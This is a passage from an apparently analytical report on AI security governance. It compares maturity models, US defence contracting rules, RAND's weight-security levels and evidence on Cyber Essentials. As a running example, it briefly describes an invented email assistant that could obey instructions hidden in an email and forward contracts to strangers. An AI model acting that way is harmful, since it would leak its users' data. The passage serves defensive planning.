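The United States will instead rely on contracts for military AI. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, orders the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI that the department acquires. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), lists subjects the framework must cover, including insider threats, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering, and the theft or exposure of systems and data. Like Article 15, the section does not list controls. The department must draw on existing documents, such as NIST's SP 800 series, as far as it can.

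Congress was more explicit than the EU about how to choose the controls. Security must be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risks of someone stealing or tampering with a system. The department must focus on the most capable AI systems, and its strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems. It must also weigh the benefits of better security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

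Once the department amends its purchasing regulations, the framework will be binding on contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. As an example of what can happen to contractors that don't comply, the law firm Freshfields cites settlements the Justice Department reached throughout 2025 with companies that had accepted cybersecurity terms in government contracts without doing the work needed to meet them.

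That experience makes the wording of the AI requirements important. A contractor can check whether it rotates its keys every 30 days, but not whether its system will "withstand adversarial attacks". If the contract requires the latter, the contractor may refuse it or sign without knowing whether it can comply. Officials who want enforceable terms will probably prefer requirements like key rotation, which could leave contractors with many rules about keys and logs and few about whether a skilled attacker can fool the model. An agreed test, with a named tester, a fixed budget and a limit on successful attacks, would be a better basis for a contract than either kind of requirement.

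Contractors have time to prepare. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework and requires only a progress report to Congress by 16 June 2026. The department has to build on its existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, under which it assesses contractors that handle certain kinds of regulated data. That scheme began with the defence act for fiscal 2020 and was not final until autumn 2025. If the AI requirements take as long, they will arrive in about 2031, though the department should be faster this time because it can extend an existing scheme.

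## Maturity models for AI security programmes

A requirement such as OWASP's on key rotation checks one practice in one system. The board of a company with forty AI systems also wants to know whether anyone would notice that a key was overdue for rotation, and whether the systems that staff connect next year will get the same care. To assess this, organisations can use a *maturity model*, a scale of levels that describes how developed their security practices are.

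A maturity assessment uses answers or evidence about a company's practices, such as whether it keeps a list of its AI agents. It usually assigns a level to each area, perhaps 2 for identity management and 3 for incident response. The company then picks a target level for each area and plans its spending around the gaps. These levels differ from those in OWASP's AISVS, which sort requirements for a single system, and from CIS's Implementation Groups, which sort safeguards by cost and difficulty.

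### What each level asks

The SANS Institute's *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026), a free questionnaire from an organisation that trains security staff, has 15 questions, each scored from 0 to 5. One question is whether AI agents have their own limited credentials and a documented human owner. The right-hand column below applies it to assistant B, the invented email assistant that can send messages.

| Score | What SANS looks for | What B's owner might have |
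|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Agents share or reuse credentials that belong to people or other services | B logs in with the sales director's password |
| 2 | Some agents have their own credentials, with inconsistent limits | B has its own account, which can also open the finance folder |
| 3 | Every agent has its own identity, limited access and a documented human owner | B can reach only its mailbox, and a named manager answers for it |
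| 4 | A formal process covers each identity from creation to removal, with automatic key rotation | B's key changes by itself and stops working when the firm retires B |
| 5 | Agents get permissions only when the context calls for them | B can send a message only after a user has asked it to |

The order makes practical sense, since nobody can rotate B's key until B has its own, but it doesn't reflect how much each step protects B. Going from 3 to 4 does nothing against planted instructions, while going from 4 to 5 could help a great deal. The scale also omits human approval of outgoing mail, which B's owner could introduce at any score and which would save the owner far more than it costs.

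### From software processes to machine learning

The five-level scale comes from the Capability Maturity Model, which originally rated how well an organisation defines and controls its software development processes. It is based on the idea that a company with orderly processes gets good results more reliably than one that depends on a few talented people. This is plausible for routine work such as installing updates, but less obviously true of defending a language model, where a company can follow its processes consistently and still have a weak defence.

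OWASP adapted the maturity model to software security in its Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM). SAMM doesn't mention AI explicitly, but OWASP SAMM's *Navigating the AI Frontier* (2026) argues that practices such as threat modelling, testing and incident response still apply. It calls SAMM a starting point and says users will need more specific frameworks to find the right controls.

*MLSMM* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2023) tries to supply some of that detail by combining SAMM with ATLAS. It takes 19 security practices from ATLAS's mitigations, assigns them to phases of machine-learning development, and defines three levels for each practice. For hardening models against hostile inputs, a company reaches Level 1 when its developers do some hardening as best they can, Level 2 when it hardens every model in a standard way, and Level 3 when hardening is built into training rather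 than done in reaction to events.

Those levels measure how consistently a company hardens its models, not how well the models resist attacks. Two companies could both reach Level 3 even if attackers fool one company's models 5% of the time and the other's 60% of the time. The criteria for using *ensembles* (several models that decide together) come closer to measuring protection, because Level 2 requires a company to add or remove them in response to specific threats.

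Jedrzejewski and colleagues call their model "prescriptive" because it offers advice, and contrast it with "descriptive" maturity models such as BSIMM, which summarise what other organisations do. Yet their model doesn't prescribe a level. Each organisation sets its own target for each practice, so it still has to decide how much hardening is worthwhile. The paper was an early proposal, and they left testing the model with companies to future work.

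### Four models in ten months

Several publishers released maturity models for AI between August 2025 and June 2026. *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)*, a review by Cycode, which sells security tools for software developers, covers the four below and a fifth from Accenture and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The fifth rates AI adoption in general, and risk and governance is one of its eight dimensions.

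OWASP's AI Maturity Assessment is the broadest of the four models. Tripwire describes it as an adaptation of SAMM whose eight domains include responsible AI and privacy as well as design, testing and operations. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) covers only a company's security programme. *SANS AI Security Maturity Model eBook* (Cochran, 2026) also rates how well the security team uses AI in its own work. *Infosecurity Europe* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports the launch of OWASP's second model, the Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model, which is for agents.

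| Model | What it rates | Levels | Basis for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP AI Maturity Assessment (August 2025) | Eight domains, including ethics and privacy | Three | A questionnaire or an audit of evidence |
| SANS (May 2026) | Protecting AI, using AI for defence, and governance | Five | Scores of 0 to 5, with at most 2 for claims without documents |
| Cloud Security Alliance (May 2026) | 12 categories of a security programme | Five, with nothing to meet at Level 1 | Indicators, each with evidence for an assessor to examine |
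| OWASP Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model (June 2026) | Each agent, compared with the company's oversight | Nine types of agent and five levels of governance | The company places its own agents on a grid |

"Level 3" is the highest level in OWASP's first model but the middle level in the SANS and Alliance models, so a supplier's claim of "Level 3 AI security" means little unless the supplier names the model. Even then, a buyer should ask which areas the supplier rated. OWASP's first model includes work on fairness that the Alliance's model mostly omits, and a rating under either model would not show whether the product on sale is secure.

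### The Alliance's model and the AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance divides the 12 categories of its maturity model into three domains. The first covers foundations such as governance, identity and monitoring. The second covers the security of models, applications, data and infrastructure, and the third covers continuing work such as assessing suppliers and responding to incidents. A company at Level 1 has no coordinated AI security, and so nothing to measure, while a company at Level 5 has a fully automated programme that improves itself.

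Each category has one to three *control objectives* at each level from 2 upwards. The Alliance uses them as indicators and chose them because they help to distinguish one level from the next. At Level 2, for example, a company might manually compare purchasing records, network logs and a staff survey to find out which AI tools people use. That shows some organisation, but it is not a good permanent arrangement. The Alliance therefore keeps such indicators out of its AI Controls Matrix, which lists controls that a company should want.

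The Alliance took the structure from an older cloud security model with similar steps. In the governance row of the version IANS (2025) publishes, a company at an early level has approved its main cloud providers and is still drafting policies. At the next level, it has initial policies, a team to guide cloud use and a registry of what it runs in the cloud.

The AI Controls Matrix is a control catalogue. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026), and comes with material for assessments and audits. Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026) adds that the update expanded the coverage of controls. In the matrix, a "control objective" is a control to put in place, while in the maturity model it is a sign of how far a programme has developed.

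Some of the matrix's controls are specific. Control A&A-02, reproduced in Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, calls for independent audits "at least annually"; NIST would probably have left the interval blank. The guidance adds that assessors should have AI expertise and be independent of the teams responsible for what they assess. Control A&A-06 requires a plan for fixing what an audit finds. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tells auditors to check that each fix is at the right level, such as retraining a model or curating its data, so a developer whose model leaks personal records could not satisfy the check by rewriting its privacy policy.

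Mogull (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)*, explains that the Alliance intends the matrix for deciding which controls a particular AI deployment should have, and the maturity model for judging how the security programme behind all the deployments is developing. A company that buys software to screen job applicants would use the matrix to choose controls for that software and the maturity model to find out whether its security team would have known about the purchase.

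The model also refers to related controls in the matrix, so a company that wants to reach Level 4 in model security can look up which controls should be in place by then. This is much easier than starting with all 247. Version 1.1 of the matrix was announced about a month after the maturity model's release, so a team should check that the references still point to the right controls.

The maturity model's indicators are less settled than its structure. Mogull says that the categories and level definitions drew more than 600 comments in public review, but that the control objectives had not been through public review at release, though subject experts had reviewed them. He published them because companies needed something to use immediately, and he expects them to change. That is reasonable for a planning tool, but version 1.0 is a poor basis for a manager's bonus or a supplier's contract,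 because the score depends on the control objectives.

### How SANS limits a high score

SANS takes a weighted average of a company's scores, with 35% of the weight on protecting AI systems, 35% on governance and 30% on using AI for defence. Other profiles have different weights, such as 45% for governance in education and research. A company's overall stage can then be at most one above its governance score, and at most one above its lowest score in any of the three areas.

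Suppose a company scores 5 for protection, 5 for using AI and 1 for governance. Its weighted average is 3.6, but the caps limit it to Stage 2. The limit is sensible because a company where nobody has authority over AI may lose its good protection as soon as one engineer leaves.

The lowest-area rule makes the governance rule redundant. If governance is the lowest area, both rules give the same cap, and if another area is lower, that area sets the cap. The lowest-area rule gives an odd result for a company that scores 5 for protection and governance but 1 for detection because it hardly uses AI to detect attacks. Its average is 3.8, yet it also ends up at Stage 2. A small firm may have good reasons not to use AI in its own security work, and leaving it out doesn't make the firm's email assistant easier to attack. The Alliance avoids the problem by excluding the security team's own use of AI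 from its model.

Some of the top scores also have little to do with protection. To score 5 on governance structure, a company needs outside recognition and influence over industry standards. To score 5 on staff training, it must attract outside talent with its expertise and mentor other organisations. These may be signs of a good programme, but a company could also earn these scores by spending a lot of money on conference talks.

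Cochran recommends different target stages for different companies. The lowest target is Stage 2, for a company that only uses basic AI features in bought software. Most companies that process regulated data or offer AI to customers should aim for Stage 3 or above, and Stage 5 is for those that want AI security to set them apart from competitors.

### Matching oversight to each agent

Assigning a single maturity stage to a whole company can hide one badly supervised agent among fifty harmless ones. OWASP's Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model addresses this by assessing each agent against the company's ability to oversee it.

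The grid plots types of agent against levels of governance. Infosecurity Magazine lists six types, from "shadow AI", which staff use without approval, through assistants built into purchased products, to agents that execute code and agents built in-house. At Level 0 of governance, a company doesn't recognise the particular risks of agents, and at Level 1 it runs pilots without defined limits. Level 2 requires human involvement in high-impact decisions, and Level 3 adds live monitoring, stop switches and rules that software enforces. Cycode counts nine types and five levels in the full grid, or 45 combinations. Infosecurity Magazine also mentions multi-agent and federated systems, which would account for some of the extra types.

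Green combinations indicate adequate oversight for the agent, and red ones indicate too little. "Don't operate in the red cells," advised Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security who co-led the report. A company with an agent in a red cell can either invest in controls designed for agents or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy until the company's existing controls are enough. Reducing permissions and autonomy is often better, but many maturity models make this option easy to overlook because they reward companies for adding controls.

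The types describe how a company obtained or built an agent and what sort of platform it runs on, which is only a rough guide to the harm the agent could do. If one firm built both hypothetical email assistants, A and B would both be custom in-house agents and would seem to belong in the same row, even though A can only answer its user and B can send a contract to a stranger. B's owner should therefore still check B's permissions when its cell is green.

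### Levels defined by the attacker

The maturity models above rate how well organised a defence is. The five security levels in a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, are instead based on which attackers a developer could keep out. The report is about protecting *model weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights of an advanced model can run it without the developer's restrictions.

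*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, describes the report's method. The team identified 38 distinct ways to attack and defined classes of attacker, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced state operations. It then estimated how feasible each attack would be for each class and recommended a preliminary set of measures for each security level.

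A developer that wants to keep out criminal gangs but accepts that a major intelligence service might succeed can therefore concentrate on the attacks that gangs could carry out. The feasibility estimates provide much of what a plain list of 38 attacks leaves out, though they are expert judgements. The developer still has to decide which attackers to worry about, which depends on what its weights are worth and to whom.

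RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to the methods and know-how that make AI systems better, with 44 ways to attack and five more levels. These insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. RAND calls the framework "intentionally descriptive rather than prescriptive" and presents it as a way for a company to work out what it would need to do if it wanted to withstand a particular attacker. The framework does not recommend that the company do so.

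The highest level is not yet achievable for most uses. According to SecurityWeek, the 2024 report called it "currently not feasible" to protect internet-connected models against the most capable attackers. It also suggested that the necessary measures could take five years, partly because they include new hardware that keeps weights encrypted except during processing.

Others have since started to turn Security Level 5 (SL5) into a standard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI laboratories, data centre operators and chip providers. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote a 43-control overlay of NIST's SP 800-53, intended to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The first version concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff because developers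 have to plan these years ahead.

This reverses the usual order of a maturity model, in which a company starts with the easy practices and leaves the most demanding until last. A developer that followed the usual order could reach the final stage in 2029 and only then learn that the remaining practices require a different building. The usual order suits most companies, because they rent their models and have no weights to steal. RAND's levels measure protection against theft, so a developer at the highest level could still sell an assistant that obeys instructions hidden in an email.

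### Paperwork and self-assessment

Critics often complain that maturity models reward paperwork. The complaint has some merit under SANS, where a firm that removed B's sending function in a minute but never documented the change could score no more than 2 for it, while a firm with a well-documented but useless filter could score higher. Requiring documentation is still better than accepting every claim, because a new employee or an auditor can't rely on what only an engineer remembers, and the engineer might restore the function next month.

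The quality of the evidence matters more than the amount. A log of the unapproved AI tools that a company blocked last month is better evidence than a policy forbidding them, which shows only what managers want to happen. A test in which attackers tried to get past the block would be better still. SANS asks for "full kill-chain ATLAS coverage" in testing at a score of 4, but coverage figures don't show how many of the tests a company passes.

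Another weakness of the Alliance's indicators is that they can become less informative about the rest of a programme once scores depend on them. An indicator works if companies that meet it usually have other good practices too, but a company that wants a higher score may do only what the indicator measures. The Alliance lets companies substitute their own indicators if these represent the same level. This reduces pointless work, but it also lets a company choose indicators it already meets and makes scores hard to compare between companies.

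Organisations that assess themselves may also be tempted to score themselves generously. Cycode cites survey data in which 90% of organisations claimed to have visibility of their AI use and 59% confirmed or suspected that staff were using unapproved tools. If the same organisations answered both questions, at least 49% gave both answers. Some of them may be overconfident, while others may know about the unapproved tools because they have good visibility. In Cycode's own survey of 400 organisations, only 19% claimed *complete* visibility of where and how they used AI, so people may be more candid when a question is precise. Cycode sells tools that find unapproved AI, so it benefits if companies distrust their own answers.

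Its proposed remedy is free, though. For each claim, a company writes down a piece of evidence and the person who could produce it within one working day. If there is no evidence, it leaves the score blank. Saleme's *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis* calls for a record of who validated each claimed level, which OWASP's grid for agents lacks. A company could do both in one extra spreadsheet column. SANS already has a rule about evidence, but the person answering the free questionnaire has to apply it, so an optimistic manager can ignore it.

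Even an honest score can quickly become outdated. The OWASP SAMM team warns of "maturity inflation" when AI lets developers produce perhaps ten times as much software. Reviewers who could read 100 changes a month carefully will not read 1,000 with the same care, but last year's score will not reflect that decline.

### Cut-offs and targets

The number of stages in a maturity model and the requirements at each stage are design choices, as no one has found that security programmes develop in exactly five stages. SANS requires a documented human owner for every agent from Stage 3, but it could have chosen Stage 2, since recording a name takes little effort. OWASP uses three levels in its first model, and Cycode would prefer three honest levels with evidence to five without it.

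Conventional cut-offs can still be useful. A company that applies the same ones each year can see whether it has improved, just as a school can track its pupils with grades whose boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. But treating the distance between levels as a quantity is misleading. Going from level 2 to 3 in one area may prevent far more harm and cost much less than going from 4 to 5 in another, yet both raise the average of the two areas by the same amount.

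The Cloud Security Alliance advises most organisations against aiming for Level 5 in most categories. It suggests Level 3 or 4 in the foundational and structural categories for many large companies, and Level 2 or 3 as a starting point for smaller ones. Cycode says this advice tends to be lost by the time a maturity model reaches a steering committee, and the top level becomes the target. A board can guard against that by asking what loss each proposed step would prevent.

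People may find a maturity model useful even if reaching a higher level does little to reduce losses. Cochran reports that SANS validated its model through field assessments with practitioners and a review panel, which can reveal confusing questions and missing topics. To learn whether the stages predict harm, researchers would have to score many companies, follow them for a year or more, and compare the losses of companies with similar AI systems. Counting reported incidents alone would be misleading, because a company at Stage 4 probably notices attacks that a company at Stage 1 would miss.

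## Whether prescribed controls reduce breaches

In ordinary cybersecurity, insurers and researchers have compared the losses of organisations with and without particular controls. Much of this evidence concerns Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme the UK government launched in 2014. It prescribes five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, control of user accounts, malware protection, and prompt security updates. Organisations assess themselves for the basic certificate, while Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing. The government requires certification for some of its contracts, especially those that involve personal information.

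### Five controls against 200 vulnerabilities

In *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, Such, Ciholas and colleagues checked the five controls against 200 vulnerabilities, chosen at random from the 10,488 in a public database for a two-year period. They studied four small or medium-sized businesses in finance, scientific services, web development and hospitality. They reviewed each firm's network and interviewed staff to find out which vulnerabilities applied. Two researchers then independently judged whether the controls would deal with each one.

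Of the 200 vulnerabilities, 137 applied to at least one firm. The controls would fully mitigate 95 of these (69%), partly mitigate 40 (29%) and do nothing about the other two. In 38 of the 40 partial cases, the firm would have to wait for a supplier to release a fix.

That is a good result for five inexpensive controls, but the study didn't test them against actual attacks on the firms. The researchers assumed that each firm would apply the controls almost perfectly, and they left out phishing, insiders and targeted attacks. Attackers also don't choose vulnerabilities at random. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of research on security controls, cites a finding that attackers exploit only about 5% of vulnerabilities. The controls could do better or worse than 69% against the vulnerabilities that attackers do exploit.

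The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which helps to run the scheme, gives a more favourable figure in its *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024). It cites an earlier report by Such and colleagues for the claim that the controls mitigate 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit from the internet. The later article supports a figure that high only if partly mitigated vulnerabilities are counted as fully mitigated.

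In a sample of recorded flaws in particular products, security updates contributed to the most mitigations and access control to the fewest. Updates are the usual remedy for such flaws. The same ranking would be bad advice for the owner of assistant B, the invented email assistant that can send messages, because B needs tight permissions more than updates.

### Insurance claims by certified organisations

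Insurance data come closer to measuring harm. DSIT cites a National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) figure that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than uncertified organisations with the same policy. In her October 2024 speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cyber security minister, Clark, put the figure at 92% and said the government could now "prove" that the scheme improves security. She gave no sample size or method. In February 2026 the UK government again presented the 92% figure as "proving it works".

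A large difference in claims doesn't prove that the certificate caused it, because the firms that certify may have been safer to begin with. Suppose that in any year 1% of careful firms and 10% of careless firms make a claim, and that certification has no effect at all. If careful firms are much more likely to certify, the claims could look like this:

| Group of 1,000 firms | Careful firms | Careless firms | Claims a year |
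|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 900 | 100 | 9 + 10 = 19 |
| Uncertified | 100 | 900 | 1 + 90 = 91 |

The certified firms make 79% fewer claims, almost exactly the difference that the NCSC found, although the certificate did nothing.

DSIT found signs of this kind of selection. Certified organisations thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway, and DSIT accepts that these organisations may be more inclined towards security. Certified organisations rated their concern about falling victim to an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for those that had never certified. Certified firms may also have received their insurance free with the certificate, and some might forget to claim on it because they did not choose to buy it.

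Selection can also make the scheme look worse than it is if a comparison ignores firm size, because larger firms are more likely to be certified and tend to make more claims. About 31% of large UK businesses had the certificate in 2022–23, compared with 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff.

In the example, selection alone could never produce a difference above 90%, even if every certified firm were careful and every uncertified firm careless. To produce a 92% difference, some firms would have to be at least 12.5 times as likely to claim as others. Firms as different as a bank and a bakery might differ that much, but it is less likely among firms that hold the same small-business policy. So the controls probably prevent some claims, but the published figures don't show how many.

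DSIT's own evaluation doesn't show whether the controls reduce breaches, because it did not try to count attacks. DSIT reasoned that many organisations have never been attacked and that others may not admit it. Instead, it surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. Among the current and former holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But the uncertified organisations were about as confident in their own security, and DSIT thought they were probably overconfident.

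Clark also claimed that organisations have fewer incidents through their suppliers when they require those suppliers to certify. She may have had other data, but in the evaluation, which DSIT published on the day of her speech, only 8% of certificate holders had noticed such a reduction, and 57% found it too difficult to judge.

*Mind the security gap*, a dissertation on the scheme, notes high-profile compromises at organisations that were certified at the time. The scheme aims only at common attacks, so some breaches are unsurprising, and a few cases do not show that it has failed.

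The government could get better evidence fairly cheaply. It could compare claims under the basic certificate with claims under Plus, which would show whether independent testing is worth its cost. Both groups chose to certify, so they should resemble each other more than certified and uncertified firms do. There are enough certificates for this comparison. Organisations earned 46,245 at the basic level and 15,185 at Plus in the year to June 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low*. The government could also follow firms that certify only because a contract requires it, since they are less likely to be unusually careful. DSIT considered surveying organisations before and after certification, but chose a comparison group because it was quicker.

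### Which controls go with fewer claims

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* brings together 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from universities, that link security measures at organisations to outcomes such as insurance claims or infected computers. Reducing the *attack surface*, the parts of a system that an attacker can reach, was consistently the most effective measure. Installing security updates quickly came second.

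One of the studies is by the insurance broker Marsh, which compared firms' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims. Firms that said they "hardened" their systems, for instance by switching off features they didn't need, were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. Some of Marsh's other results were much weaker:

| Control | Times less likely to make a claim |
|---|---|
| Hardening systems | 5.58 |
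| Managing powerful accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring computers and other devices | 2.23 |
| Training staff | 1.76 |
| Filtering email | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

*Multi-factor authentication*, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, had the weakest effect of the 11 controls that Marsh tested. This is puzzling because a Microsoft study of individual accounts found that such authentication reduced the risk of compromise by 99%.

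Part of the explanation may be that a questionnaire records whether a firm has a control but not how thoroughly the firm applies it. Suppose a firm has 1,000 accounts, each with a 0.1% chance of compromise in a year, and multi-factor authentication cuts that chance by 99%. Without it, the firm has a 63% chance of losing at least one account in a year. If the firm truthfully ticks "yes" for multi-factor authentication, its chance could be 1% if it protects every account, about 10% if it misses 100, or about 40% if it misses half.

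Marsh's clients may also face more skilled attackers than the average Microsoft user. And Marsh looked at each control separately, so its figures may partly reflect other differences between firms. In a study of ransomware victims, for example, 69% of firms with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of firms without it. Multi-factor authentication doesn't help restore deleted files, so the more likely explanation is that firms using it were better prepared in general.

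Differences in threat can even make good controls look harmful. In *SoK*, a review of studies of cyber harm, Woods and Böhme (2021) show how simple statistics can link higher security spending, or installing updates, to more compromises. In an invented case, a bank faces 100 attacks a year and stops 98, while a bakery faces two and stops one. The bank spends far more on security and suffers twice as many breaches, but with the bakery's defences it would have suffered 50.

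Woods and Böhme find that security helps explain differences in rates of compromise once studies account for threat and exposure, especially when a study uses several indicators of security. A study that doesn't adjust for threat and exposure can therefore seem to contradict one that does. In 2021 they still considered the available evidence insufficient to identify which measures effectively reduce harm.

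The later review reaches more optimistic conclusions because it includes insurers' data, which academics had mostly lacked. But insurers often leave out details of their methods, and much of the evidence comes from scans of internet-facing systems, so controls inside a network get less attention. Companies are also unlikely to publish studies in which their own products fail. This is less of a concern for the two best-supported measures, because they are routine maintenance that vendors cannot easily sell.

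*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* concludes that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has one, and that laws requiring specific controls are therefore unlikely to reduce risk. The claim about implementation fits the evidence well, but the claim about laws goes too far because the studies mostly observed which controls firms had, not what happened when a law required them. The results could equally support a more exact legal requirement, such as multi-factor authentication on every account instead of a policy that mentions it.

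Exact requirements can waste effort, though. A rule to fix every vulnerability within a week would mostly apply to flaws that no attacker will use. The review favours public information that helps organisations choose what to fix first, such as the US government's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. The catalogue is a descriptive list, but it records which flaws attackers have used, which is one of the facts defenders need to make that choice.

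### An audit of three AI frameworks

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) assesses how well three AI governance documents would protect organisations that used them as security guides. The documents are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a toolkit on AI and data protection from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. Five researchers read each document line by line and recorded every "security concern", meaning a recommendation that could weaken security if followed as written. Four industry experts checked a selection of these concerns and rejected some.

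The researchers' final list has 136 concerns: 78 for NIST, 30 for the ICO and 28 for ALTAI. (One table in the paper swaps the NIST and ALTAI figures.) Many are about vague wording. For instance, NIST refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, and the ICO recommends mapping how data moves through a system but doesn't require it.

The researchers rated each concern for likelihood and severity and combined the ratings into several scores. The most striking is the "compliance-security gap":

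**gap = concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns × 100**

The ICO toolkit has a reported gap of 80%, ALTAI 75% and NIST 69%. The gap is the percentage of the flaws the researchers found that were serious. According to the paper, the ICO's figure means that 80% of high-risk problems remain unaddressed, but the formula doesn't measure that. A document whose only flaw was serious would have a gap of 100%, while one with 40 serious flaws and 40 minor ones would have a gap of 50%. The publisher could reduce the gap further by adding minor flaws.

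The reported percentages also don't match the paper's own counts of serious concerns, perhaps because the researchers used different cut-offs in different places:

| Document | Serious concerns | All concerns | Gap from these counts | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO toolkit | 19 | 30 | 63% | 80% |
| ALTAI | 17 | 28 | 61% | 75% |
| NIST | 49 | 78 | 63% | 69% (56% elsewhere in the paper) |

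On these counts the three documents are practically identical, so nobody should choose between them because of the reported ranking.

The researchers devised the scores themselves and never compared them with breaches. The five readers agreed closely on what counted as a concern, which shows that they applied their definition consistently. It doesn't show that a firm following one of the documents would suffer more attacks. The paper illustrates its concerns with well-known failures, including a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car and a data leak at Google+, but it doesn't show that either company was following one of the three documents, or that clearer wording would have prevented either failure.

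The paper's more modest point, that none of these documents is a list of security controls, is sound. The researchers say that the ICO and ALTAI documents were written for other purposes. An organisation that treats one of them as a security standard makes the same mistake as a firm that orders a test "according to the OWASP Top 10". DSIT's survey points to a similar problem in ordinary security. Among 53 organisations certified to the information security management standard ISO 27001 but not to Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five basic controls.

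To measure whether AI controls reduce losses, an insurer could ask its customers what their AI agents can do and which controls limit them, then compare claims among firms with similar agents. One insurer in the 2024 review, At-Bay, reported a claims frequency of 0.12% across all organisations. At that rate, a study would need about 39,000 firms with a control and 39,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the control halves claims. If 5% of firms suffered a loss, about 900 in each group would be enough. Studies of near misses, such as harmful messages that an approval step caught, could therefore produce useful results much sooner than studies of claims.

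### How quickly a list of controls ages

For ordinary networks, it seems exaggerated to say that attackers change their methods faster than committees can revise a list, as critics of prescribed controls often do. *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses* (Hinton, 2026) reports the NCSC's finding that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or abuse of a remote-access service. The NCSC also reported that most of the capability in recent state-backed incidents came from exploiting known vulnerabilities, not from advanced autonomous AI.

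The five headings of Cyber Essentials have lasted since 2014, but the details under them change every April. ITPro's *What businesses need to know about the update to Cyber Essentials* (2026) describes the latest changes. Organisations must install high-risk and critical updates within 14 days and turn on multi-factor authentication for every cloud service that offers it. Text-message codes are acceptable, even though Microsoft's data show that a dedicated app protects accounts better. A national minimum has to work for firms with old phones and no IT staff, so it will often lag behind best practice.

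AI is a harder case. MITRE updates ATLAS monthly and Cyber Essentials changes once a year, while NIST's first AI overlay is months behind schedule. But release counts are a poor measure of how outdated a control list is, because a new attack technique doesn't always require a new control. If researchers find ten more ways to hide instructions in an email, limiting what B can send will be as useful as before, though a filter that looks for the old hiding places could be useless within a week.

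Standards bodies can allow for this by putting durable limits, such as least privilege, in the main document and moving filter settings and test cases to an annex that they update more often. They would still have to revise the main document when the technology creates a new kind of exposure. For example, a firm could have firewalls, current software and malware protection on every laptop and still run an AI assistant that forwards contracts to unauthorized people.

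### Judgement and the burden on small firms

Firms can also follow a checklist instead of thinking about security. In DSIT's survey, 35% of certificate holders said they first certified mainly because government contracts required it, which was the most common main reason. A firm with that motive might do the minimum and stop thinking about security until the certificate expires.

About three-quarters of certificate holders in the survey said they had taken precautions beyond the five controls, and some interviewees said certification had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about. These are self-reports, and the keenest organisations may have been more likely to respond. Still, a short list of controls probably replaces less judgement than critics fear in firms that had exercised little before. Among organisations that had never certified, 72% used no other security scheme, standard or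 set of principles.

The risk is greater for a company that already has good security staff. If an auditor wants a record of every update, an engineer may spend the afternoon producing records instead of investigating why the sales team's new agent can open the payroll folder. A customer or regulator could reduce this risk by accepting a well-argued alternative to a listed control, as the draft European standard for high-risk AI allows, but someone competent would then have to assess the argument.

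Certification takes the most work for small firms, relative to their size. If it takes 40 hours, that is four hours per employee at a firm of ten but less than ten minutes per employee at a firm of 250. Large customers add to the burden when they require certificates from their suppliers. Certificate holders told DSIT that a third of the contracts they had signed in the previous year required a certificate.

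The NCSC took this into account when it designed Cyber Essentials. According to its *Cyber Essentials brochure*, outside experts suggested many additional controls. The NCSC asked whether each would make a tangible difference against the attacks the scheme was meant to stop, recognised that every addition would make certification harder and more expensive, and kept the list at five. A scheme for small firms that use AI would also need a short list, since few of them could work through the 191 requirements in OWASP's AI verification standard.
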